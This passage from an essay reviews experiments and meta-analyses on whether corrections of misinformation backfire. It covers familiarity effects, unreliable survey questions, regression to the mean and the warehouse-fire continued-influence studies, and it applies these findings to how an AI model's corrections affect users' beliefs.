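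After half an hour, the older adults misremembered 28% of the "false" claims as true if they had seen them once, and 17% if they had seen them three times. After three days, the figures were 28% and 40%, so the extra warnings now seemed to do harm. Younger adults benefited from extra warnings even after three days, misremembering 24% of the claims they had seen once and 14% of those they had seen three times.

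The jump from 28% to 40% amounts to only about one more mistake per person, in a group of about 16 people, because each person saw nine "false" claims once and nine three times. The experiment also compared three warnings with one and had no group without warnings, so it can't show whether a warning leaves people more convinced than saying nothing would. It tested whether people remembered a label, which isn't quite the same as what they believed. For ethical reasons, Skurnik and colleagues used only true claims and labeled half of them false, so anyone who "misremembered" the aspirin claim as true was right about aspirin.

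The other early study used a leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that set facts about flu vaccination beside myths such as "The side effects are worse than the flu". Schwarz and two colleagues gave some people this leaflet, gave others a version with only the facts, and gave a third group nothing. Readers of the full leaflet mistook 4% of the myths for facts right after reading it and 15% half an hour later. They rarely mistook facts for myths at either point, so random forgetting alone doesn't explain the increase. After half an hour, they also had a lower opinion of flu vaccination and were less inclined to get vaccinated than people who had read nothing, whereas the facts-only version still helped.

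The researchers never published this study, and most people know it through Schwarz's chapter, which doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the fall in vaccination intentions. The chapter also doesn't report how many of the myths people believed when they had read nothing. The rise from 4% to 15% is therefore evidence of forgetting, and only the results for attitudes and intentions show a backfire.

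The facts-only version may also have done better for a simpler reason. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) point out that people who read the facts-only version had three facts to remember, while the others had three facts and three myths. Everything in the shorter version was true, so its readers couldn't mix up the facts and the myths.

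Press coverage made the leaflet look worse. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reported that older people who read it misremembered 28% of the false statements as true within 30 minutes and 40% after three days. These figures came from the 2005 experiment, which did not involve the leaflet. The 28% was also for claims seen once, while the 40% was for claims seen three times.

Schwarz advised that leaving myths out and repeating the facts would usually be safer. The first edition of *The Debunking Handbook* (2011) also recommended avoiding the myth where possible.

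### Testing the leaflet and the vaccine myths

In 2013 another team retested the CDC leaflet, measuring what people knew about the flu vaccine beforehand and a week later. Misconceptions fell most among people who read myths alongside facts and least among people who read only facts, the opposite of what Schwarz's advice would predict.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues borrowed the flu items from Schwarz's chapter and added myths about alcohol, animals, the brain and hypnotism. In one experiment, 197 Australian students read short corrections. Some stated the myth first ("Alcohol promotes sleep") and then refuted it, some gave the explanation first, and some never mentioned the myth ("Sleep is adversely affected by alcohol"). One or three weeks later, students believed the corrected myths less than myths they had read nothing about, whatever the format of the correction. Leaving the myth out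 gave no advantage, and stating it first worked slightly better than putting the explanation first.

The researchers measured these effects with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in students' answers that a difference between conditions explains after other known influences are set aside. The correction's format explained at most 2%. When the researchers included the myths that nobody had corrected, the figure was 28%, so whether students got a correction mattered far more than its format.

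One result favoured starting with the facts. In an experiment on climate change with 588 Americans, people who read the myth first later guessed that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who read the fact first, or only the fact, guessed about 88%, closer to the true figure of 97%. But this measure was a single question, and the other two measures showed no difference.

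The strongest published case for familiarity backfire came from *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017). The researchers gave people in Italy and Britain ten vaccine myths paired with facts. A week later, these readers were more likely than a comparison group to believe that vaccines cause autism and serious side effects. The study had 120 participants in four groups.

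Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated that experiment with 380 people in Britain. They added a group that saw the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, but no facts. If familiarity causes backfire, this group should have shown it most clearly, because its members had plenty of repetition and almost nothing else to remember.

No group believed the myths more than the comparison group, which had read about unrelated healthcare topics. Immediately after reading, people who saw myths with facts were less worried about side effects (a partial eta squared of 3.5%) and less inclined to link vaccines with autism (1.8%). A week later, these effects had shrunk to 1.5% and 1.3% and were no longer statistically significant under the study's strict test. The bare labels made no reliable difference. None of the materials changed people's willingness to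 vaccinate, so the study didn't reproduce the drop in intentions that Schwarz had reported.

Ecker and colleagues also counted the people whose belief in the myths rose. Immediately after reading, belief had risen in 5% of those who saw myths with facts and in 20% of the comparison group, who read about medical errors. After a week, the figures were 12% and 10%, so increases were about equally common in the two groups.

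The 2017 result may have been a fluke of a small sample, especially since the study measured each belief with a single survey question, and such measures tend to be unreliable. Ecker and colleagues suggest that worldview might also explain the result, because Italians were then more sceptical of vaccines than the British. They found no backfire among the most sceptical third of their participants, but even that group was only fairly mild in its scepticism, so worldview remains a possible explanation.

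A 2017 experiment addressed the worry that corrections that repeat a false claim could strengthen older people's belief in it. Researchers presented each false claim three times while correcting it, and tested younger and older adults after delays of up to three weeks. The corrections lowered belief in the false claims in every condition, including among older adults who had read only a brief correction.

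### Myths the reader has never met

Most of these myths were already well known. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, warned that articles setting myths against facts can spread the myths further. A myth's familiarity increases most for people who first meet it in a correction, and they have no settled belief for the correction to weaken. They may also know too little about the subject to remember why the claim is false, and may suspect that nobody would bother to deny it unless it were partly true.

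A team of psychologists tested this in 2020 in three online experiments with 1,718 people. They chose obscure claims, some true (such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn) and some false. Some participants read only fact-checks, which stated each claim and marked it "TRUE" or "FALSE" without explaining why. A week later they rated how strongly they believed the claims. To detect people who still reasoned as if a false claim were true, the psychologists also asked questions that didn't mention the claims but whose answers would depend on them.

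These are the averages for the false claims, on scales from 0 to 10. Higher numbers mean more belief in the claim or more reasoning in line with it.

| Experiment | Reasoning: no fact-check | Reasoning: fact-check | Belief: no fact-check | Belief: fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (371 people) | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Second (939 people) | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| Third (408 people), easy side task | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
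| Third, hard side task | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment found a backfire. People who had read the fact-checks scored about a third of a point higher on reasoning in line with the false claims, although their belief in the claims was no higher when they were asked directly. The effect disappeared when the second experiment repeated the first with larger groups. In the third, participants had to memorise a pattern of dots while they read. The fact-checks still helped a week later when the pattern was easy, but made no clear difference when it was hard, even though distraction should weaken memory for the verdict while leaving the claims familiar.

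The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers recruited the people who saw no fact-checks separately and gave them only one session, while between a sixth and a third of the others never came back for their second. But all three experiments had this weakness, and a backfire appeared in only one.

The second experiment also gives the best evidence that familiarity does work against corrections. Among people tested immediately, the word "FALSE" cut belief from 4.29 to 2.37. Among those tested a week later, belief was 3.99, and the difference from 4.29 could have been chance. "TRUE" held up much better, raising belief in the true claims from 3.77 to 5.56 immediately and to 5.71 after a week. We'd expect this if familiarity supports "TRUE" and undermines "FALSE". Familiarity can apparently wipe out most of a bare correction within a week, but it rarely does more than that.

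In 2023, another team looked at news stories because an earlier study had reported a backfire when a story denied something readers had no reason to suspect. In one of the new stories, a football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman says this was "not due to a failed drug test". Some readers had already seen a suggestion that he failed one, while others saw the idea only in the denial.

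Among 276 people tested straight away, those who saw only the denial were not significantly more likely to blame drugs than those who saw neither the suggestion nor the denial. A second experiment with 604 people used rating scales and a partly different set of stories. Immediately afterwards, a denial on its own moderately reduced reliance on the false explanation (a standardised effect of 0.48, where 0.5 is conventionally medium). After a week the effect was close to zero (0.04), but again there was no backfire.

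The third experiment, with another 276 people, found a possible exception. The researchers included denials that people had reason to doubt, such as a city spokesperson saying that a new stadium hadn't caused the city's deficit. When readers explained the deficit in their own words, those who had seen the denial were more likely to blame the stadium. One of them reasoned that if officials said it wasn't the stadium, it probably was. The rating scales showed no such effect. Written answers are prone to this result because hardly anyone mentions a stadium they haven't read about, so the number who blame it can only go up.

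Even if this backfire is real, it comes from distrust and has little to do with familiarity. It may also be reasonable, since a self-serving denial can be a clue that the denied claim is true. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant would be announcing, unprompted, that its maker had not been selling users' conversations.

### When an AI answer should mention the myth

A user who asks where to buy apricot seeds for cancer has already brought up the myth, so saying once that apricot seeds don't cure cancer adds little familiarity. It also makes clear which claim is false. If the reply also covers diet and chemotherapy, a vaguer correction such as "that isn't supported by the evidence" could refer to any of several claims.

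The 2020 experiments also suggest that corrections help people more when they have already seen the claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the false claims with no verdict rated them 5.06 a week later, while people who had read the claims and then the fact-checks rated them 3.82. For people who had never seen the claims, the fact-checks made a difference of only 0.30.

Familiarity is also a reason for an assistant to say early whether a claim is true. In a second experiment, with 51 younger and 31 older adults, Skurnik and colleagues showed some claims twice with only question marks beside them, then revealed on the third showing whether they were true. Twenty minutes later, older adults misremembered as true 35% of the claims labeled false this way, compared with 24% of those they had seen once with the label attached. When the label came with every showing, repetition improved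 people's memory for it. An assistant that discusses the apricot claim warmly for several messages before calling it false is repeating the claim without a label, which is the less helpful kind of repetition.

An assistant that brings up a myth unprompted may introduce the user to it. Suppose the user had asked only how to help their mother cope with nausea, and the assistant added a list of false cancer cures to ignore. The user may never have heard of most of them, and just labeling each one "false" might have no effect after a week. The list could also make the user more doubtful of true statements about the topic. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found this effect in people who read only debunked myths, though the way they ran the test may partly explain it.

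An AI still has good reason to raise some myths before the user does. If the family is about to join a patient forum where people recommend apricot seeds, a warning could prevent a poisoning. The warning should mention the risk of cyanide, because an explanation gives the user more to remember than a statement that the claim is false does.

This is close to the advice in the 2020 edition of *The Debunking Handbook*. Skeptical Science tells readers not to avoid debunking for fear of backfire, and says that repeating a myth while refuting it is safe in many circumstances and can make the correction clearer. Ecker and colleagues, who cite the handbook, add that people should avoid needless repetition and may do best to ignore a myth that has little following and poses little risk. An assistant can often tell from the user's message which myths the user already knows, while writers who address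 the public have to guess.

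## How unreliable survey questions produce apparent backfire

Several of the backfires described so far appeared in one experiment and disappeared when researchers repeated it with more people or clearer questions. Random error in survey answers can explain much of this pattern. People rarely answer the same question exactly the same way twice, so after any correction some of them will report a stronger belief than before, even if the correction weakened everyone's belief.

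### Test-retest reliability

Ratings shift for many ordinary reasons. Someone who wavers between 7 and 8 may pick one today and the other next month, and others misread the scale. In the defence-spending study by Wise and colleagues, one participant agreed with the chatbot that spending should fall and then chose a higher rating, apparently by accident.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two sets of answers that the same people give to the same questions at different times. A correlation of 1 means the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict them at all. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for 49 survey questions that 2,058 people answered twice, about four weeks apart. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues give 0.70 as the usual minimum for a single question.

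A low figure may mean that the question is confusing, or that people have no settled belief for it to measure. Few people have a firm view on whether Marmite contains meat, for example.

### A worked example

Suppose a correction lowers every reader's true belief in apricot seeds by exactly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, so that nobody backfires. Each rating equals the reader's true belief plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors have a standard deviation of 2, meaning that about two-thirds of them are smaller than 2 points. The change that a researcher sees is then:

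measured change = −1 + (second error − first error)

Suppose a correction lowers every reader's belief in a claim by 1 point, and the ratings before and after it each contain an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 points. A reader appears to believe the claim more after the correction if the second error exceeds the first by more than 1 point, which is 1 ÷ 2.83 = 0.35 standard deviations above the average difference of zero. In a normal distribution, 36% of cases lie above that point, so the correction appears to backfire on more than a third of readers even though it worked on all of them.

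If the question is more reliable, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. A reader then appears to backfire only if their difference is more than 1.41 standard deviations above average, which is true of 8% of readers. With no correction, half of readers move up by chance and half move down, whatever the size of the errors.

| Share of readers whose rating rises | Error of 2 | Error of 0.5 |
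|---|---|---|
| By any amount, after the correction | 36% | 8% |
| By any amount, with no correction | 50% | 50% |
| By 2 points or more, after the correction | 14% | almost none |
| By 2 points or more, with no correction | 24% | 0.2% |

Real scales use whole numbers, so many people give the same rating twice and fewer move in either direction. But an error of 2 points is realistic. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 2.5 across people, the reliability is 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 2²), or 0.61, the same as in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. With an error of 0.5 points, it would be 0.96.

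Averaging the answers to several questions about the same belief reduces error, because the errors in individual answers partly cancel. Four questions would halve the error and cut the share of apparent backfires from 36% to 24%. Reaching 8% would take 16 questions. The questions must also measure the same thing, and researchers can disagree about whether they do. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a five-question scale of vaccine attitudes from 2015 that was fairly reliable, but another team reanalysed it one question at a time because they thought the questions covered separate beliefs.

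### Regression to the mean

Random error can also make some people appear to backfire. Those who give a very low first rating include many whose error happened to be negative. Their next error will be about zero on average, so their ratings tend to rise towards everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the average rating is 5 and the reliability is 0.61. People who first rated the apricot claim at 1 were 4 points below average. Without a correction, we should expect them to be only 0.61 × 4 = 2.4 points below average next time, at 2.6. If a correction lowers their belief by 1 point, they end up at 1.6, which is still higher than their first rating. A researcher who looked only at these people would think the correction had backfired among sceptics. With a reliability of 0.96, they would end up at about 0.2, below their first rating, and the researcher would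 see that the correction worked.

The 2015 vaccine study seems to be an example. The researchers gave 315 adults either a correction of the autism myth, information about the diseases that vaccines prevent, or an unrelated science text. The people who liked vaccines least changed their attitudes most, while those who liked vaccines most appeared to become less favorable. Worldview can hardly explain why keen supporters of vaccines would resist good news about them, and the researchers attributed the result to regression to the mean.

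Regression can also make corrections look more effective than they are. In the example above, people who first rated the claim at 9 would fall to 6.4 after the same one-point correction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which 102 people saw a chatbot's false statement corrected by the chatbot itself, an expert or a web page. People who had believed the statement more strongly changed their ratings more, and the correlation between initial belief and change was 0.50. But everyone saw a correction, so we can't tell how much of this was regression. Random error alone would produce a correlation of 0.44 if the ratings had a reliability of 0.61, and 0.50 if their reliability was 0.5.

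### Testing 21 false claims

In a 2022 paper, Swire-Thompson and colleagues directly tested whether unreliable questions could account for backfire. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. The false claims ranged from obscure trivia to political claims adapted from Wood and Porter, who had picked theirs to provoke a worldview backfire. About half of the participants read a correction immediately after rating each false claim. The rest, the test-retest control, read none. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment 388 people completed both sessions, and in the second 532 did.

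The corrections lowered belief on average, while belief rose slightly in the control group, probably because the claims had become more familiar. If familiarity raised belief in both groups, comparing the two groups could hide a familiarity backfire. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, which people gave before any repetition. The corrected group still believed the false claims less, by more than one standard deviation.

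No claim backfired reliably on either comparison. The claim that Marmite is meat-based came closest. In the second experiment, people who had read the correction believed the claim more strongly than the control group had at first. The difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for having tested 21 claims.

They also counted the people whose belief rose by at least 2 points, since a one-point rise might just mean someone was wavering between two numbers.

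| Average share of people whose belief in a claim rose by 2 points or more | After a correction | With no correction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| Second experiment | 14.1% | 24.8% |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures for the second experiment, but the statistical test and the conclusion match the order shown here. Rises were nearly twice as common among people who had read no correction as among those who had, and no single claim had a significantly higher rate of rises in the corrected group.

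These rates are close to the 14% and 24% in the worked example, where nobody backfired. The match is partly luck, because real corrections don't lower everyone's belief by the same amount. But it shows that random error of a realistic size could produce all of these rises.

The researchers weakened the first experiment by running the two groups at different times instead of assigning people at random. When they assigned people at random in the second experiment, the results barely changed.

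The share of corrected people whose belief rose ranged from about 3% for one claim to 34% for another. This apparent backfire was more common for claims measured with less reliable questions, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire in the two experiments. The researchers measured reliability in the control groups and backfire in the corrected groups, so careless answers from the same people can't have created the link.

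Importance and strength of belief, the two proposed causes of backfire, were worse predictors of it. Claims that people considered important, to themselves or to society, were no more likely to backfire than other claims. Claims that people believed strongly at the start were less likely to backfire, although this was clear only in the second experiment. Worldview backfire predicts that both kinds of claim should backfire more.

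Unfamiliar claims appeared to backfire more often, as the familiarity account predicts, but people also answer questions about them less consistently. After the researchers allowed for reliability, unfamiliarity explained no more of the apparent backfire in the first experiment and only a little more in the second. With only 21 claims, they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues had already linked backfire to single-question measures. Across 72 measures from 31 studies, 81% of the reported backfires came from measures with a single question, though only about half of the measures were of that kind. Backfire appeared in 37% of the single-question measures and 8% of the others, consistent with 13 out of 35 and 3 out of 37. Researchers who ask several questions may also be more careful in other ways, so we can't conclude from these figures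 alone that unreliable questions were responsible.

These results don't rule out that corrections really do backfire for a small number of people. Suppose that, in the worked example, the correction raised the true belief of 5 in every 100 readers by 1 point and lowered everyone else's by 1 point. The share whose rating rose by 2 points or more would increase from 14.4% to 15.5%, a difference that an experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss. The participants were also somewhat more liberal and educated than Americans in general, and the researchers hadn't sought out committed conspiracy theorists.

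### Small groups and many comparisons

Averaging the answers of a small group leaves much of the random error that a large group would cancel out. The 2005 backfire among 33 conservatives came from groups of about 16 people. Suppose one group of 16 reads a correction that lowers belief by 1 point, another group of 16 doesn't, and both rate the claim once afterwards. With the same spread of beliefs and errors as in the worked example, the corrected group will still have the higher average about 19% of the time. With 500 people in each group, the chance is less than one in a million.

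Small groups also make any statistically significant backfire look large, even if the true effect is zero. With 16 people in each group, the averages must differ by about 2.2 points to count as significant.

The risk grows when researchers make many comparisons. A correction that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the wrong direction. Researchers who test five claims in four political groups make 20 comparisons. If those comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false backfire is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Readers who hear only about the comparison that showed backfire can't tell that there were 19 others.

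The groups reported to backfire vary widely. Besides the conservatives, Palin admirers and vaccine sceptics of earlier studies, the 2020 review lists Republicans reading about climate change, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and attentive right-wing participants reading a made-up story about politicians misusing public money. If the groups vary because different topics threaten different people, as a defender of the effect could reasonably argue, then researchers should be able to name the group in advance, which the review recommends.

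### Counting people who move the wrong way

A March 2026 study shows how several of these problems can combine. It tests "phase-aware" corrections, designed to avoid provoking readers who distrust the institutions behind ordinary fact-checks. Each correction describes how different groups, such as physicists, medical researchers and critics of new technology, see a claim, and includes a prompt to compare their views. The corrections mostly leave out the verdict, which makes them similar to softened corrections.

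The study counted any move away from the truth as backfire. The backfire rate was 39.3% after ordinary fact-checks and 13.6% after phase-aware corrections, which seems like a strong argument for leaving out the verdict.

The sample was 45 students at one Austrian university, divided among three groups. The paper reports 158 observations, although 45 people rating three claims could give at most 135. The theory predicted the most backfire among people who distrusted institutions, but only five participants across all three groups did. On average, fact-checks didn't shift their beliefs in either direction.

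The third group was a control that received no information, and 25.9% of its observations also moved away from the truth. The control and the ordinary fact-checks differed by 13 points, or about seven or eight observations. Chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight, even if every observation came from a different person. The control group also spent about seven minutes writing down arguments for and against each claim, so it doesn't show how much ratings drift when people do nothing.

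The scoring is a more serious problem. One fact-check corrected the false claim "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", but the analysis treats this claim as true, so it counts a drop in belief as a move away from the truth. Unless the researchers had already reversed these ratings, the largest "backfire" in the study, an average of 1.42 points, was a successful correction. Reversing the score for this claim changes the average effect of the ordinary fact-checks from 0.39 points away from the truth to 0.57 points towards it. The average then becomes 0.09 points for the phase-aware corrections and zero for the control.

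The claim that city trees significantly reduce air pollution has a similar problem. The researchers scored it as true, but their fact-check explained that the effect is small and that trees can make pollution worse in narrow streets. A reader who understood this might sensibly lower their rating of the claim, and the researchers would count that as a backfire.

Only the claim that 5G phone networks seriously damage health was both plainly false and scored as false. Belief in it fell by 1 point after the ordinary fact-check and by 0.32 in the control group, but rose by 0.12 after the phase-aware correction. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but these results don't support dropping the verdict.

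Even with correct scoring and a good control group, a backfire rate can show only whether a correction made increases in belief ratings more or less common. It can't show which people actually came to believe the claim more, and it counts a one-point increase the same as a six-point increase. A low rate may also mean only that the correction hardly affected anyone.

Studies of AI answers have begun to report similar figures. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's answer, and rate them again. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position. People could see their first rating when they gave the second, which should have reduced random error. But even a one-point shift counted, and nobody rated the claims twice without seeing an AI answer.

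Many of these people had misunderstood the AI. Participants misread which side the AI had taken in about a tenth of cases, and in 75% of those they moved against its real position, compared with 13% of the rest. When Wu and colleagues instead used the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share of cases with a move against it fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Someone who misreads an answer and then follows it needs a clearer answer, and softening the answer would not make it clearer.

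### A checklist for claims of backfire

These questions are worth asking whenever someone claims that an AI's correction backfired:

1. Did belief in the false claim rise? An angry reply doesn't show this, and neither does a rating that stayed the same.
2. Did a randomly chosen group rate the claim twice without a correction, and did the researchers count its changes in the same way? Wise and colleagues counted conservatives' rises as backfire after the chatbot that argued for cuts, but not after the neutral one.
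3. How reliable was the measure? A single question with no reported reliability is weak evidence, especially about people who started near one end of the scale.
4. How many people were in the group that backfired, did the researchers name it in advance, and how many other comparisons did they make?
5. Was the claim clearly false, did the researchers score it as false, and did participants understand that the AI had called it false?
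6. Were the participants real people? In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), balanced information made people less hostile to the opposing political party, but it made simulated people played by the AI model GPT-5.1 more hostile.
7. Did the result appear again in a new sample?

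## How much corrections help and how long the effect lasts

Corrections rarely strengthen a false belief. Whether a plain correction is worth making also depends on how much it weakens the belief and how soon the belief returns.

### The warehouse fire

The classic evidence that corrections work only partly comes from experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, in which students read about a warehouse fire, a subject unrelated to politics or identity. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the first experiment. Students read a series of short messages suggesting that a short circuit in a closet might have started the fire. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Another group learned straight away that it was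 empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first kept mentioning the flammable materials when explaining the fire. The gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

These students had no stake in what was in the closet, so a threat to their identity can't explain the continued influence effect here. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, looked for an explanation in how people piece a story together. They gave each of 81 students one of four versions of a story and counted the answers that fitted each possible cause.

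| What students read | Answers fitting the paint and gas | Answers fitting arson |
|---|---|---|
| The closet held paint and gas cylinders | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| The same, then a correction: the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| The same correction, plus news of petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| The closet was empty from the start, plus the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone had almost no effect, even though 95% of the students who read it could recall it afterwards. Adding the rags as another explanation brought the count close to that of students who had never read about paint and gas in the closet, although only 75% of the students who read about the rags recalled the correction. Having another explanation evidently helped more than remembering the correction clearly.

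The usual explanation is that people want a coherent story. The warehouse fire involved explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain. If the closet was empty, the reader no longer has a cause for the explosions. According to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, readers seem to prefer a story containing something they know is false to one with a missing cause. Arson gives them another cause to use instead.

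Johnson and Seifert also tested whether having paint and gas in mind was enough to make students use them as an explanation. In another version of the story, a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most students remembered this, but on average they gave only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas explanation, compared with 3.88 among students who had read that the materials were in the closet.

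An alternative explanation doesn't completely remove the claim's influence. Students who learned about the rags still mentioned the paint and gas directly about three times each, and later experiments have usually found some remaining influence too. The classic comparison may also exaggerate the effect. Laurent and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed its result. But they also describe two experiments from 2019 in which the comparison group read the correction without the original claim. That group mentioned the paint and gas just as often as people who had read both. Perhaps reading about paint in that closet, even in a denial, is enough to suggest it as a cause.

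The user in the apricot seed example, who wonders about a neighbour's recovery, also needs another explanation. Saying only that apricot seeds don't cure cancer leaves the recovery unexplained. If the assistant adds that the neighbour may also have had surgery or chemotherapy, the user has another possible cause to consider.

Correcting the claim immediately doesn't seem to avoid the problem. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave some of their 64 students the correction in the very next message and others several messages later. The two groups drew about the same number of conclusions from the false claim. The wording may have mattered a little. Students who read a direct statement that there were no cans of paint or gas cylinders in the closet referred to them less than students who read a more roundabout correction, but the difference was not statistically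 significant.

### What the averages measure

In the fire experiments, researchers can compare people who read a correction with two other groups. The misinformed group reads the false claim without a correction, and the untouched group never reads the claim. The first comparison shows how much the correction reduced the false belief, and the second shows how much of the false belief remains. A correction that removes half of a false belief therefore looks useful when compared with the misinformed group but inadequate when compared with the untouched group.

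Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments into an average. They often report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If a correction has a *d* of 0.39, the average person who read it believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of the people who didn't read it.

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found a moderate benefit from corrections. Their overall correlation of 0.35 converts to a *d* of about 0.75, using the formula *d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²), which assumes the groups are the same size. Corrections worked much better on misinformation that researchers had made up and participants had just read in the laboratory (*d* of about 1.1) than on misinformation from the real world (*d* of 0.28).

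For politics, Walter and Murphy's figure converts to 0.30. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants, found nearly the same effect, 0.29. The two projects share an author and may share many experiments, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. *Fact-Checking* also found weaker effects when fact-checkers refuted only part of a claim or graded it by degrees on a "truth scale". This is some evidence against softening corrections in conversation, which often involves doing the same.

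Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction*, measured how much misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, they found a correlation of 0.05, or a *d* of about 0.10. This effect is much smaller than the 1.5 in the warehouse experiment, and it barely reached statistical significance. But the average combines good and bad corrections. Corrections worked better when they gave a coherent account or came from the source of the original error, and worse when people had heard the claim several times or from someone credible.

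These averages all favour correcting over staying silent, as do more recent experiments. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested six conditions with about 620 people in its second experiment. Debunking AI-generated misinformation reduced people's reliance on it, while discrediting the source in advance made no significant difference. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs* found no backfire among Chinese university students, although the false stories still influenced some of them.

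### The dispute over science misinformation

A prominent 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, of the University of Pennsylvania, seemed to disagree. It concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". Their overall *d* was 0.19, which fell to 0.11 after they fixed some coding errors. Neither figure differed significantly from zero.

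In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Joe Simmons of the statistics blog Data Colada objects that this average combined two opposite things. He compares it to judging a diet. Someone who hoped to lose ten pounds has lost five. We could count the five pounds lost as a success or the five remaining as a failure, but it would be absurd to average +5 and −5 and conclude that the diet did nothing.

Chan and Albarracín had similarly counted the benefit of corrections as positive and the misinformation that persisted as negative, then averaged them all. In a made-up example of what this does, people who never saw the misinformation rate the apricot claim at 2 out of 10, and misinformed people rate it at 6.

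| Rating after a correction | Reduction achieved | Misinformation remaining | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (fully corrected) | 4.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6.0 (no effect) | 0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 7.0 (backfire) | −1.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

A pooled score of zero means that the correction worked halfway, while a correction that had no effect would score −2. The pooled score also depends on how many studies of each kind exist, which has nothing to do with how well corrections work.

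When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, corrections reduced belief by 0.48, while a misinformation effect of 0.39 persisted. Taken at face value, these figures mean the corrections removed a little over half of what the misinformation had added. Simmons warns against quoting even these averages, because the experiments behind them differ so much. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis, and blamed the null result on "inappropriate pooling".

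In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended combining the two kinds of result. Their main aim had been to learn which features make corrections work better. Only 28% of the experiments reported both kinds of result, so combining them let the researchers use more of the evidence. They also found signs of publication bias. Studies of ineffective corrections seemed to be missing from one set of results, and studies where little misinformation persisted from the other. The combined results looked more balanced.

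The first point is a fair reason to pool results when comparing features. The second is weaker, because two sets of results that lean in opposite directions can look balanced when combined, even if their average isn't useful. The possible bias still matters because published estimates of how much corrections help may be too high.

The reply also calls a negative pooled score "a backfiring effect", which is a much looser use of the word than usual. In the table, the correction that lowers belief from 6 to 4.5 has a negative score, even though people believed the claim less afterward.

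The two sides then argued over how other researchers had read the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues counted 18 papers, out of 52 later ones, that cited it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín accepted only six of the 18. They excluded several because they cited the pooled result, including one that called debunking "ineffective on average". The corrections had removed about half of the misinformation's effect, which few readers would guess from that phrase.

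The two sides hardly disagree on the main factual question. Chan and Albarracín put the benefit of corrections at 0.39 and say they never suggested it was zero. They think it is too small to be comforting, since a modest drop in belief may not change what anyone does. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, came out two weeks after the critique. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, who co-wrote the critique, both helped write the statement.

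The comparison with the misinformed group is the relevant one for an assistant deciding whether to correct a user, because the user has already heard about apricot seeds. The other comparison is useful afterwards, as a reminder that one correction probably hasn't removed all of the misinformation's effect.

### How quickly the effect fades

The best evidence that the effects of corrections can last comes from Porter and Wood, whose American experiments had found no backfire effect. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), they tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

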